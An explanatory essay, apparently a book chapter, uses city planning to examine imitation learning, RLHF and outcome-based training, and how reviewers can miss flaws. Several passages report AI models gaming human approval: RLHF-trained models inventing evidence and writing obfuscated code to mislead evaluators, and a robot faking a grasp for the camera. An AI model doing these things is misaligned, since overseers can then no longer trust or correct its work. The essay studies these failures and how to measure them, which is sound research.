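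De Haan and colleagues address this by training a network that can act on any subset of the features, then finding the right subset by experiment. They can ask the expert what to do in selected situations, or let the system act and measure its reward. In city planning, a planner can say whether the school would still belong there without the bus stop. The answer reveals why the planner chose the site, but finding out whether the choice improves the district would require building the school there.

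*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a paper on robot control, calls causal confusion a "standing hazard". Researchers have found fixes for individual cases, but nobody has shown that any of them works on another. The general remedy is to keep asking the expert, which is expensive.

### Few examples, each for its own site

The 200 districts contain 10,000 decisions, but these decisions are not independent pieces of evidence. Once a planner has chosen a ring road, for example, dozens of later decisions follow from it.

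Each plan is also designed for a particular place and time. St. Louis had a severe housing shortage when it was planning its post-war housing. Heathcott cites a 1945 survey in which only about 0.5% of the city's rental homes were vacant. A dense project for 15,000 tenants made sense then, but by 1970 the city had lost over 200,000 people. An AI system trained on the drawing without information about the shortage cannot tell when to copy the density.

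This makes it hard to choose how old the examples should be. Recent plans suit current needs, but their delayed downsides have not yet appeared. Plans from sixty years ago have had time to fail, but their designers planned for different transport, family sizes and weather.

### How one bad decision leads to others

The system learns from situations that good planners got into, but its own decisions can lead to different ones. Suppose it decides to run a main road through the only park. No admired plan contains such a road, so the system has no example of what to do next and its next decision is more likely to be bad too, a problem called compounding error.

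*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) builds on a result Ross and Bagnell published earlier that year. If a system trained to imitate an expert errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, it can make as many as T²ε errors on average over T decisions. With 50 decisions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 25 errors.

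*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition: after its first error, the system may never get back on track. If every decision from the first error onwards is bad, decision number t is good only when the system has made no error so far, which has a probability of 0.99^t. The average number of bad decisions is therefore

(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 10.9.

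If errors didn't affect later decisions, the average would be only 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. The average of 10.9 combines the roughly 60% of plans that have no errors with the rest, which have about 28 bad decisions each. With 100 decisions per plan, the average rises to about 37, compared with 1 if errors had no effect on later decisions. Real planning is somewhere between these extremes, because some errors, such as a badly placed kiosk, spoil much less of the later plan than others, such as a badly placed main road.

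### DAgger: corrections from an expert

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. For a planning system, it would work as follows.

1. Train the system on the expert's plans.
2. Let the system draw plans of its own.
3. At each stage of these plans, ask the expert what to do next.
4. Add the answers to the examples and train the system again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the version that performs best.

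The researchers tested this on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A system trained by ordinary imitation of a human driver kept falling off, and more laps of data did not help, because the driver's laps were all similar and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the system stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, the imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger added the positions where the imitator got stuck to the training data, and the imitator learned to get out of them.

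DAgger helps most when the expert can recover from mistakes. If one wrong decision leads to at most u bad decisions once the expert takes over, the system makes roughly u × T × ε extra bad decisions on average, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the system itself encounters. If a planner could always limit the damage to three decisions, the average would be about 1.5 extra bad decisions out of 50. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without such an assumption, no method can avoid the growth with T², even if it can query the expert during training.

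An archive of drawings cannot provide the answers for step 3, because it doesn't record what the planners of an admired district would have done with a main road through their park. Instead, a planner has to look at the system's flawed, half-finished plan and say how to continue. This might be feasible, since 20 rounds of 10 plans require 10,000 answers, which take about 830 hours at five minutes each. But the answers also have to be right. A planner who overlooks the flood risk will approve building on the meadow in every round, and DAgger will then make the system copy that mistake more reliably.

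### When long plans are not a problem

Compounding may be less serious than the calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that the system errs on 1% of decisions however long the plan is. Foster and colleagues instead limit the chance that the system departs from the expert anywhere in the plan. They prove that this chance can depend only on the number of example plans, not on how many decisions each contains.

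Their result needs several conditions. Training has to use the logarithmic loss, which is already standard. The model has to be capable of representing the expert exactly, and it has to use the same parameters for every decision, as most neural networks do. If the expert also always makes the same choice in the same situation, the system's average loss compared with the expert is at most

8R × ln(2N/δ) / n,

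where R is the range of possible total scores, N is the number of candidate models that training chooses from, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and n is the number of example plans. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert.

For city planning, the difficulty is n, the number of example plans. With a million candidate models, a 5% chance of failure and 200 plans, the formula allows a loss of 70% of the whole range, which guarantees little. With 2,000 plans it allows 7%. This is a worst case, and actual performance may be much better. But admired plans come from many planners who would make different choices, which weakens the guarantee. The main part of the loss then shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many plans.

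Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that errors can again grow with length when the model cannot represent the expert. This can happen when the expert knows something the model cannot observe. Planners walk around a site and talk to residents, and a system that receives only the map cannot reproduce decisions based on those conversations. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can also grow exponentially with length in systems with continuous actions, such as a steering angle. A planning system that picks each location from a list avoids that problem.

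None of these results guarantees a plan better than the expert's. Foster and colleagues compare the system only with the expert, and they don't assume the expert is good.

### Can the copy be better than the original?

A system trained on people's examples can sometimes outperform those people. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained systems to predict the next move in chess games from a public database of about a billion games. They trained each system only on games by players rated up to a set limit. The systems trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The system trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

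The gain came from lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a system favours its most probable option. At a temperature of 1, the system picks each option as often as the people in its examples did. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their basic model, a system at this setting cannot beat the best of those people. At a temperature near 0, it almost always picks the most probable option, which amounts to a majority vote among them. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes many of their blunders. The researchers suspect that the 1500 system failed to improve because better players' moves were less varied.

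The same could happen with a school site. Suppose 60 of 100 planners choose the best site and the other 40 are spread evenly over eight worse ones. A system that copies the proportions picks the best site 60% of the time, and one that takes the majority vote always picks it. But in the collection of riverside districts, 71% of the plans built on the meadow, and a majority vote would raise that to 100%. The vote removes individual mistakes but repeats shared ones in every plan, including the harms that the profession overlooks. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

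In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with invented facts and simulated experts. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on all their statements answered over 80% of questions correctly. But the experts' errors were independent by design, and the researchers note that real people who lack expertise often share misconceptions.

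They describe two other ways for a model to surpass its sources. It can learn each subject from whoever knows it best, provided that experts write mostly about what they know. It can also combine facts that no single source has put together. Both are more promising for correcting mistakes that planners share. If planners overlook floods but hydrologists do not, a system that learns from both might leave the meadow open. But it would need the hydrologists' reports, which a collection of admired plans does not include.

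### Inferring what planners wanted

A system trained with inverse reinforcement learning might outperform the demonstrators, because it pursues their goals instead of copying their actions. But Christiano and colleagues object that no data can show which model of people's thinking is right, and this objection applies even to a single decision about the meadow.

Suppose two planners both value 500 extra homes at 5 points, and building on the meadow creates a 33% chance of a flood within twenty years. The first planner counts a flood as a loss of 20 points but believes the chance is only 5%, so this planner expects to lose 1 point and builds on the meadow. The second planner knows the true chance but counts a flood as a loss of only 10 points, so this planner expects to lose 3.3 points and builds there too. Their drawings are identical, but a system that pursued their goals with accurate knowledge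 should leave the meadow open for the first planner, whose expected loss is really 6.6 points, and build on it for the second.

Drawings of other sites where the flood risk was obvious could help tell the two apart. This works only for harms that planners sometimes notice.

Constraints cause similar confusion. The architects of Pruitt-Igoe first proposed a mix of high, medium and low buildings, but it exceeded the federal cost limit, and an official insisted on identical eleven-storey buildings. Bristol reports that one of the architects, Minoru Yamasaki, wrote in 1952 that low buildings were "unquestionably more satisfactory". A system trained only on the final drawings might wrongly infer that the architects liked towers.

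### Testing the method on old plans

Developers can estimate how much imitation misses by training a system on plans that people admired at some past date and checking its output for problems discovered later. For example, they could train it only on plans admired by 1956, have it design a project for 15,000 tenants in St. Louis, and check the design for hazards that *Architectural Forum* reported in 1965. These included galleries where gangs attacked residents, exposed steam pipes that burned people, and windows from which three children had fallen before the housing authority installed grilles.

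Suppose 60% of the training plans have unguarded upper windows. If about 60% of the system's plans have them too, it has copied the mistake from its examples. A figure near 100% would suggest that a majority vote has spread the mistake to nearly every plan. A figure far below 60% would be evidence that the system had learned something most of its demonstrators overlooked.

The developers would have to keep later knowledge out of the training data. A current language model's training data includes accounts of the demolition of Pruitt-Igoe, so they would need a model trained only on text from before 1956. They should also count only faults that clearly come from the design. A tower should not count as a fault in itself, given the evidence from Cochran Gardens and New York. Repeating the test with later dates would show whether newer collections do better, but the most recent plans would have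 an unfair advantage because their faults have had the least time to appear.

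## Training on people's judgements of plans

A city can also let the system draw its own plans and have people judge them. Nobody has to write a formula, and the system can go beyond plans that already exist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this approach works for behaviour that people can recognize but can't demonstrate or define. Its best-known example is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. People cannot show the robot how to move its joints, and it was unclear what formula would reward a good flip, but anyone can watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip.

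### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Three processes run at the same time.

1. The system acts, and RL adjusts it to earn a higher score from the reward model.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model so that it predicts these choices better.

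The reward model gives each output a score r. The probability that a person prefers output A to output B is assumed to be

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two plans' scores. If plan A scores 2 and plan B scores 1, the predicted probability that a reviewer prefers A is 73%. If the reviewer prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.3. If the reviewer prefers B, the loss is about 1.3, and training moves the two scores closer together. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

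The researchers asked people for comparisons instead of scores because the comparisons were more consistent. The backflip took 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the systems did, and the reward model scored the rest.

People have to keep making comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, one system learned to play the video game *Pong* without losing points but also without scoring any, in endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted, from comparisons that included no such rallies, and later comparisons could have corrected it. DeepMind (2017), which developed the method with OpenAI, presented continued human feedback as a safety feature because people can spot undesired behaviour and correct it.

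### When people do not know a good plan on sight

Judging something is usually easier than making it. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) gives the example that most smartphone buyers can tell which phone they prefer, though few could build one. This is why RLHF can train a system to do things its reviewers cannot. But Leike, one of the method's inventors, expects it to start failing as AI systems take on harder tasks, because people's ability to evaluate the work does not improve as the systems do. He is unsure whether anyone has a good way to judge economic policies.

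In the riverside district, suppose 75 of 100 reviewers prefer plan A, which builds over the meadow, to plan B because they see more homes and shorter journeys and overlook the flood risk. The reward model will learn to score plan A about 1.1 points (ln 3) higher than plan B, since that gap predicts a 75% preference. If the reviewers had known about the flood risk, perhaps only 30 would have chosen plan A, and its score would have been about 0.8 points lower than plan B's. With 100,000 comparisons instead of 100, the reward model would estimate the same wrong gap more precisely.

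The 2017 method allows for lapses of attention by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Random errors like these largely cancel out. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano said that even a judge who erred at random 40% of the time would be fine.

A bad result can have two causes. The reward model may fail to predict people's judgements, as in *Pong*, where more comparisons would help. It may also predict those judgements correctly when the judgements themselves are wrong, as with the meadow. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports an early case of the second problem. A robot meant to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI concluded that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

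### How optimization gathers the flaws that reviewers miss

A city might accept these errors if its reviewers caught most flaws. Suppose a system draws 1,000 plans, of which 100 have a serious flaw, and reviewers reject 80 of those. They approve the other 920. Only 20 of these, or 2.2%, are flawed, which looks like a good safety record.

The city then builds the approved plan that looks best. Suppose the appearance scores of the 900 sound plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 20 missed plans have the same standard deviation but a mean of 2, because skimping on drains and other things reviewers cannot see frees money for squares and façades.

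| Plans with an appearance score | Sound | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of any size | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Above 1 | 143 | 17 | 11% |
| Above 2 | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Above 3 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 72% |

The reviewers are equally careful in every row. The share of flawed plans rises because the city selects for appearance, which the flaw improves. This is Goodhart's law applied to approval. In this example, each extra point of appearance multiplies the odds that a plan is flawed by about 7.4 (e²), and a plan that scores 2.9 is as likely to be flawed as sound.

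Unlike picking from a fixed set, RL makes later plans more like the ones that scored well, so the next 1,000 plans would include more than 20 with flaws that reviewers miss. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone.

The share of flawed plans among those selected depends heavily on how much the flaw improves a plan's appearance. If the missed plans had a mean of 0.5, only 9% of the plans above 3 would be flawed. If they looked no better than sound plans, the share would stay at 2.2% however selective the city was. City planning is vulnerable because safety features such as drains and open meadows use money and land that could go to something visible.

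### Models that learned to persuade

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with real reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, which averaged 34 per program.

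The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. A general one had learned from users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models. A task-specific one had learned from people's judgements of such arguments. For programming they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

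Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They earned more when they judged correctly, and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
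|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed, so the models became more convincing without becoming better. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance.

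The reading model learned to invent more plausible evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed all of these tests but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set but immediately failed one of the evaluators' tests.

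How far this result carries over to ordinary RLHF is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reading model had seen only the start of each passage during training, which was too little to work out the answer to about 86–88% of the questions. The reward models did not see the passage at all. A model trained without the information it needs to answer correctly can only learn to sound convincing.

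When the researchers gave a newer model and the general reward model the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retest the other two setups. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut off at the end, but the researchers doubted that this explained most of the effect.

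In a section of *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real reviewers have no time to check long documents. The original paper had not mentioned this. The critics have a good case that the experiment overstates how much ordinary RLHF misleads people on questions that reviewers can check. But city planning resembles the faulty setup more than the repaired one, because reviewers must judge a plan without seeing the next fifty years, much as the reward model scored answers without the passage.

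Further evidence comes from *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which measured misleading language before and after RLHF. The share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose to over 80%. On a marketplace test, all four kinds of misleading language it measured became much more common. The increases were smaller on a test of political neutrality: about 10 percentage points for weasel words, 6 for empty rhetoric, and 4 each for unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how strongly it affects models in practice.

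### Why errors in AI work may be harder to find

People also draw flawed plans that get past reviewers, so AI plans should be compared with human plans. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the AI Security Institute paper on errors in AI-run safety research, gives reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones.

The paper contrasts fuzzy tasks with crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria and answers that experts agree on. Recognizing a bus in a picture is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Judging what a body of research implies is fuzzy and hard to supervise, and whole fields have got it wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

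*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives five reasons why AI errors on such tasks may escape review more often than human errors.

- **Optimization pressure.** Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they do not, as with the 20 flawed plans.
- **Alien mistakes.** Reviewers know how people go wrong. An AI agent might give a test for deceptive behaviour a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.
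- **Arguments people cannot follow.** A solution may rest on concepts that no reviewer has.
- **Shared origins.** Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.
- **Volume.** AI agents can produce more work than reviewers have time to read carefully.

Shared origins matter most when a city relies on many reports. Suppose ten AI-written studies all find the riverside district safe from floods, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten use the same rainfall forecast, and a 10% chance exists that the forecast is wrong enough to invalidate them all, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 10%. A council that treated the reports as independent evidence would be far too confident that the district is safe.

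The paper is an argument and does not measure how often reviewers miss AI errors compared with human ones. It also notes that most fields eventually correct their mistakes, because later work or real-world results expose them. Safety research may not get that chance if a mistake leads to the release of a dangerous system. A city can correct its mistakes, but people may have lived with them for decades by then.

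Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about evaluating ordinary empirical science, where he thinks people have a good record. He expects more trouble with conceptual research, where the only way to check an idea is to think about it. City planning raises both kinds of question. Engineers can compare a traffic model with counts from existing streets, but no test can settle how many extra homes would justify the flood risk.

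### The particle accelerator

A careful city might refuse any plan its reviewers do not fully understand. Christiano described the drawback of such a policy to 80,000 Hours with the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or they can reject it and keep rejecting everything they do not understand, which means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things" the AI could do.

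Approving or rejecting plans that no engineer can follow can be expensive either way. Suppose a planning system makes 100 such proposals for the river. Ninety of them would each save the city €1 million, and the other ten would each cause €20 million of damage. Approving them all would lose €110 million overall, and rejecting them all would give up €90 million of savings. The city can't approve only the good proposals because its reviewers can't tell which ones they are.

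If reviewers reward only plans they understand during training, they limit what the system can discover, much as imitation does. The system may also learn to write explanations that make reviewers feel they understand. If reviewers reward plans they cannot follow, they have to judge them by something else, such as how confident the argument sounds.

Christiano hoped to escape the dilemma by using AI to help people judge. He thought a debate between experts could often convince someone with slightly less expertise, but that society has a poor record when the gap in expertise is very large.

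### Would better reviewing be enough?

A council can improve judgement by appointing a panel of experts, giving them more time, and consulting the public. The AI Security Institute researchers consider better judges and structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and revise their own. Each of these measures fixes some problems, so the researchers are too quick to expect them to fall short because human judgement is fundamentally limited.

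A panel helps if its members overlook different flaws. Suppose three reviewers check each of the 1,000 plans and reject any plan in which at least one of them finds a flaw. Each reviewer still misses 20 of the 100 flawed plans.

| Reviewers | Flawed plans missed | Share flawed above a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 72% |
| Three, with 15 flaws that none of them can see | 15 | 66% |
| Three, who miss flaws independently | 0.8 | 9% |

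Three architects with the same training might be close to the middle row. An architect, a hydrologist and a sociologist would do better, so a city that can afford only three reviewers should choose them from different fields. But even with the best panel, the share of flawed plans among the top scorers is four times the 2.2% that one reviewer let through before selection.

More time helps when the answer is somewhere in the material. In the reading task, three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct answers, so the evaluators struggled largely because they had only three minutes. A hydrologist with the drawings and a week to study them might well find the flood risk. Extra time helps less with a harm that the drawings do not show. Effort alone was not enough in the programming task either. Wen and colleagues found that the evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs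 written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes.

Reviewers' time also costs money. In the 2017 experiments, hired reviewers needed three to five seconds per comparison. If a panel of three needed a week to compare each pair of city plans, 900 comparisons would take about 52 person-years. A large city could pay for that once, but reviewers would have to keep making comparisons as the system changes. A city plan is also much more complicated than a backflip, so training would probably take more than 900 comparisons.

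Public consultation provides information that experts lack. Residents can say how much they value a short journey or a quiet street, which helps with the fuzzy part of the task, and they often know local facts, such as which corner floods after heavy rain. But they are no better than experts at spotting a kind of harm that nobody has seen before, and the people who will live in the district in forty years cannot take part. A system trained on residents' votes will also learn which pictures and promises win votes.

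### Planting flaws to measure what reviewers miss

Reviewers can't report the flaws they miss, but a city can plant flaws in plans and count how many the reviewers find. Leike proposed a version of this for AI systems, run like a medical trial. The experimenters take a real answer from an AI system and make a second version with a subtle flaw. Each reviewer sees one version, chosen at random, and says whether it contains a flaw and where. Because the experimenters planted the flaw, they can tell whether a reviewer found it, even if nobody could grade the original answer.

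Suppose a city takes 200 plans and plants one flaw in each of 100 of them.

| Planted flaw | Plans | Found |
|---|---|---|
| A fire engine cannot reach some homes | 40 | 39 |
| The school is too small for the district | 30 | 29 |
| The main drain is too narrow for a severe storm | 30 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The city can use the overall rate of 80% to estimate how many flawed real plans got through. If the reviewers reject 80 real plans for flaws and find 80% of all flaws, there were about 100 flawed plans, and about 20 got through. With only 100 planted flaws, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. The rates for each kind of flaw are more useful, because training will push the system towards narrow drains. The 100 unaltered plans show how often reviewers report a flaw that the experimenters did not plant. These reports may be false alarms or real flaws.

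The city should repeat the test during training, using the same kinds of flaw in plans from newer versions of the system. If reviewers found 12 of 30 narrow drains at the start and only 4 of 30 later, while the reward kept rising, the system would have learned to draw plans in which bad drainage is harder to notice. The city can also use the test to compare panels or to check whether an extra day of review is worth the cost.

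The accuracy of the estimate depends on the planted flaws. Leike acknowledged that the flaws people planted in an earlier study of summaries were not very hard to find. Reviewers may also notice signs of tampering, such as a drain drawn in a slightly different style, without understanding the flaw itself. Leike suggested having AI systems write subtler flaws, or discarding flaws that people find easily. The AI Security Institute researchers propose a contest in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The researchers could then catalogue the errors that the second team missed.

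Testers can plant only flaws they recognize, so the true rate of missed flaws may be higher than the test suggests. A housing authority in 1955 could have planted blocked fire exits and undersized boilers in its plans, but it probably would not have planted lifts that stopped only at every third floor, because the architectural press was praising them.

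## Training on real or simulated results

A city could also build the plan, wait, and score the system on the results. If the river floods the riverside district, the plan loses points even if no reviewer thought about the meadow. Christiano and colleagues accepted that people may be able to judge such work in the very long run, but called such feedback "very slow to learn from". The city would also have too few districts to learn from and no easy way to tell which decision caused which result.

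### Too few districts

Suppose the city wants to know whether shared courtyards increase contact between neighbours over twenty years. Districts differ for many other reasons, so it picks some at random to have courtyards and compares the averages. If courtyards raise contact by 0.2 standard deviations (a fifth of the typical spread among districts), the number of districts needed in each group is

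2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 20,000 residents per district, the two groups would house 15.7 million people, and the experiment would take twenty years to answer one question.

Bigger effects can be detected with fewer districts. If a third of districts on built-over meadows flood within twenty years and none of the others do, about 20 districts in each group would be enough, provided they are on different rivers. The city could also test several features in the same districts by assigning each feature separately at random. But features interact. For example, courtyards may only work where the shops are close. Detecting an interaction as large as the effect of a single feature takes four times as many districts as detecting the single effect.

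RL would need many such trials, one after another. Ten twenty-year trials would take two centuries, and the system that laid out communities in Beijing tried more than a million plans during training.

### Which decision caused the result

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is plausible for one decision among many. Suppose each of a plan's 50 decisions raises or lowers the district's twenty-year score by 1 point, and outside events, such as a recession or a new employer, typically move it by another 7 points. Among districts that made the same choice about courtyards, scores then have a standard deviation of about 10 (√(49 + 49)). Switching to courtyards changes the score by 2 points, or 0.2 standard deviations.

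Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit for a result. Basic RL handles it crudely. If a district scores below average, training makes all 50 of its decisions less likely, including the good ones. These mistakes cancel out only over many plans.

Long tasks have this problem even when the result comes quickly. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that one attempt at a task near the limit of a model's ability can take more than a million tokens (pieces of words) of output. If the task is graded only as pass or fail, the whole attempt produces just one yes-or-no result for training.

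People can sometimes tell which decision caused an outcome from a single case. A hydrologist can trace a flood back to the built-over meadow without comparing hundreds of districts, but it is much harder to trace loneliness back to the garage entrances.

### How much a distant harm counts

RL usually maximizes a discounted sum of rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₁ is the reward in year 1, r₂ the reward in year 2, and so on. The discount factor γ is usually a number slightly below 1. At 0.95, a harm in year 20 counts for 0.36 (0.95²⁰) of the same harm today, and a harm in year 50 counts for 0.08. Designers have technical reasons to discount, since it keeps the sum finite and stops noisy distant rewards from disturbing training. But the factor also determines how much the system takes future residents into account.

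Suppose the 500 extra homes in plan A add 5 points immediately, and each serious flood subtracts 20 points. With a 2% chance of a serious flood each year, the expected loss is 0.4 points a year before discounting.

| Discount factor | Weight of a harm in year 20 | Expected flood loss over 50 years | Choice with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1 | 20.0 | Leave the meadow open |
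| 0.95 | 0.36 | 7.0 | Leave the meadow open |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 3.6 | Build on it |

An engineer who lowers the factor from 0.95 to 0.90 to make training more stable has also decided to build on the meadow.

### What highways did to American cities

When the United States began its interstate highway programme in 1956, most engineers and officials expected the roads to ease congestion and revive city centres. About fifty years later, economists published strong evidence against both expectations.

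Cities with more roads could have more traffic even if roads did not cause it, because governments may build roads where they expect more traffic. To separate cause from effect, Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, studied 228 metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They predicted how much interstate highway each area would have from three old maps: explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850, the railways of 1898, and a 1947 highway plan. Explorers could not have anticipated modern commuters, so if areas on their routes have more highway and more driving, after allowing for population and geography, the highways probably caused the driving.

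The preferred estimate was an elasticity of 1.03, meaning that 10% more lane-kilometres of interstate lead to about 10% more driving on them. Traffic per lane, and therefore congestion, stays about the same. Using only one map at a time gave estimates between 0.75 and 1.10. Duranton and Turner found that 10% more highway made residents drive about 1% more and increased truck traffic by 10–20%. It also attracted new residents, but drew little traffic away from other roads. The highways probably didn't relieve congestion, but they did benefit the people who made the extra journeys.

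*Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (Baum-Snow, 2007) studied 139 metropolitan areas between 1950 and 1990. Their total population grew by 72%, while the population of their central cities, within 1950 boundaries, fell by 17%. The paper also used the 1947 highway plan, which was meant to connect distant cities and serve national defence. The plan probably did not reflect local demand for commuting, because it did not give more highways to cities that grew quickly in the 1940s, although those cities later built more. The paper estimated that each new highway through a central city reduced its population by about 18%, and that central cities would have grown by about 8% without the interstates. *Urban Transport Expansions, Employment Decentralization, and the Spatial Scope of Agglomeration Economies* (Baum-Snow, 2011), which covered 1960 to 2000, found that highways moved homes out of the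 centre more than they moved jobs.

Both studies relied on an old plan that happened to have largely ignored commuters. Their estimates describe the average effect of highways, and they came half a century too late to be used to reward anyone for a plan drawn in 1956. They can still improve early indicators and simulators, the two quicker substitutes for real results.

### Early indicators

An early indicator, or surrogate, is an early result that helps predict a later one. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these indicators into one prediction.

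1. Take older districts with known results after three years and after twenty, and fit a formula that predicts the later results from the earlier ones.
2. Apply the formula to the three-year results of new districts.
3. Compare the predictions for new districts with and without courtyards.

Suppose that in the older districts, each extra neighbour whom residents knew by name after three years went with 0.5 more points of welfare after twenty years, and each extra percentage point of residents moving out per year went with 0.3 fewer points. If courtyards lead residents to know two more neighbours by name and reduce yearly departures by one percentage point, the predicted gain is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3 points.

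This requires an assumption called surrogacy, which is that once the city knows a district's early results, knowing whether it has courtyards does not help predict its later results. Building on the meadow violates this assumption. After three dry years, a district on the meadow may have the same journeys and friendships as one beside it, but it still has a 2% chance of flooding every year. Athey and colleagues prove that without surrogacy, if the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. The method also assumes that early and late results are related in the same way in old and new districts, which might not hold if people start working from home or the climate changes.

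The researchers tested the method on nine years of results from a job-training programme in California. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, fitted the formula on three other sites, and tried to predict the programme's effect on employment in Riverside. The true effect, averaged over nine years, was 6.4 percentage points.

| Early results used | Average effect so far | Prediction from the surrogate index |
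|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Six quarters of data gave nearly the right answer seven and a half years early, while the simple average was almost double the correct figure. But data from only three quarters gave a prediction a third too low, and the researchers needed the nine-year results to find out that six quarters were enough. They propose building a library of indices that have passed such tests. A city would need twenty-year results for many districts before it could add an index for courtyards.

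Online companies have much experience with this problem, because they usually test a change for a few weeks but want to know its effects over months or years. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the views of 26 experts, who mostly agreed that a change's early and late effects are rarely opposite. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 tests at Netflix. The predictions and later results led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time, but the predictions identified only 65–79% of the changes that the later results showed to be worth launching.

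The exceptions resemble the city's problem. Facebook removed some of its rules against low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. The experts named content quality as one of the areas where such reversals are more common. Narrow drains could follow the same pattern, with an immediate benefit and damage that comes later.

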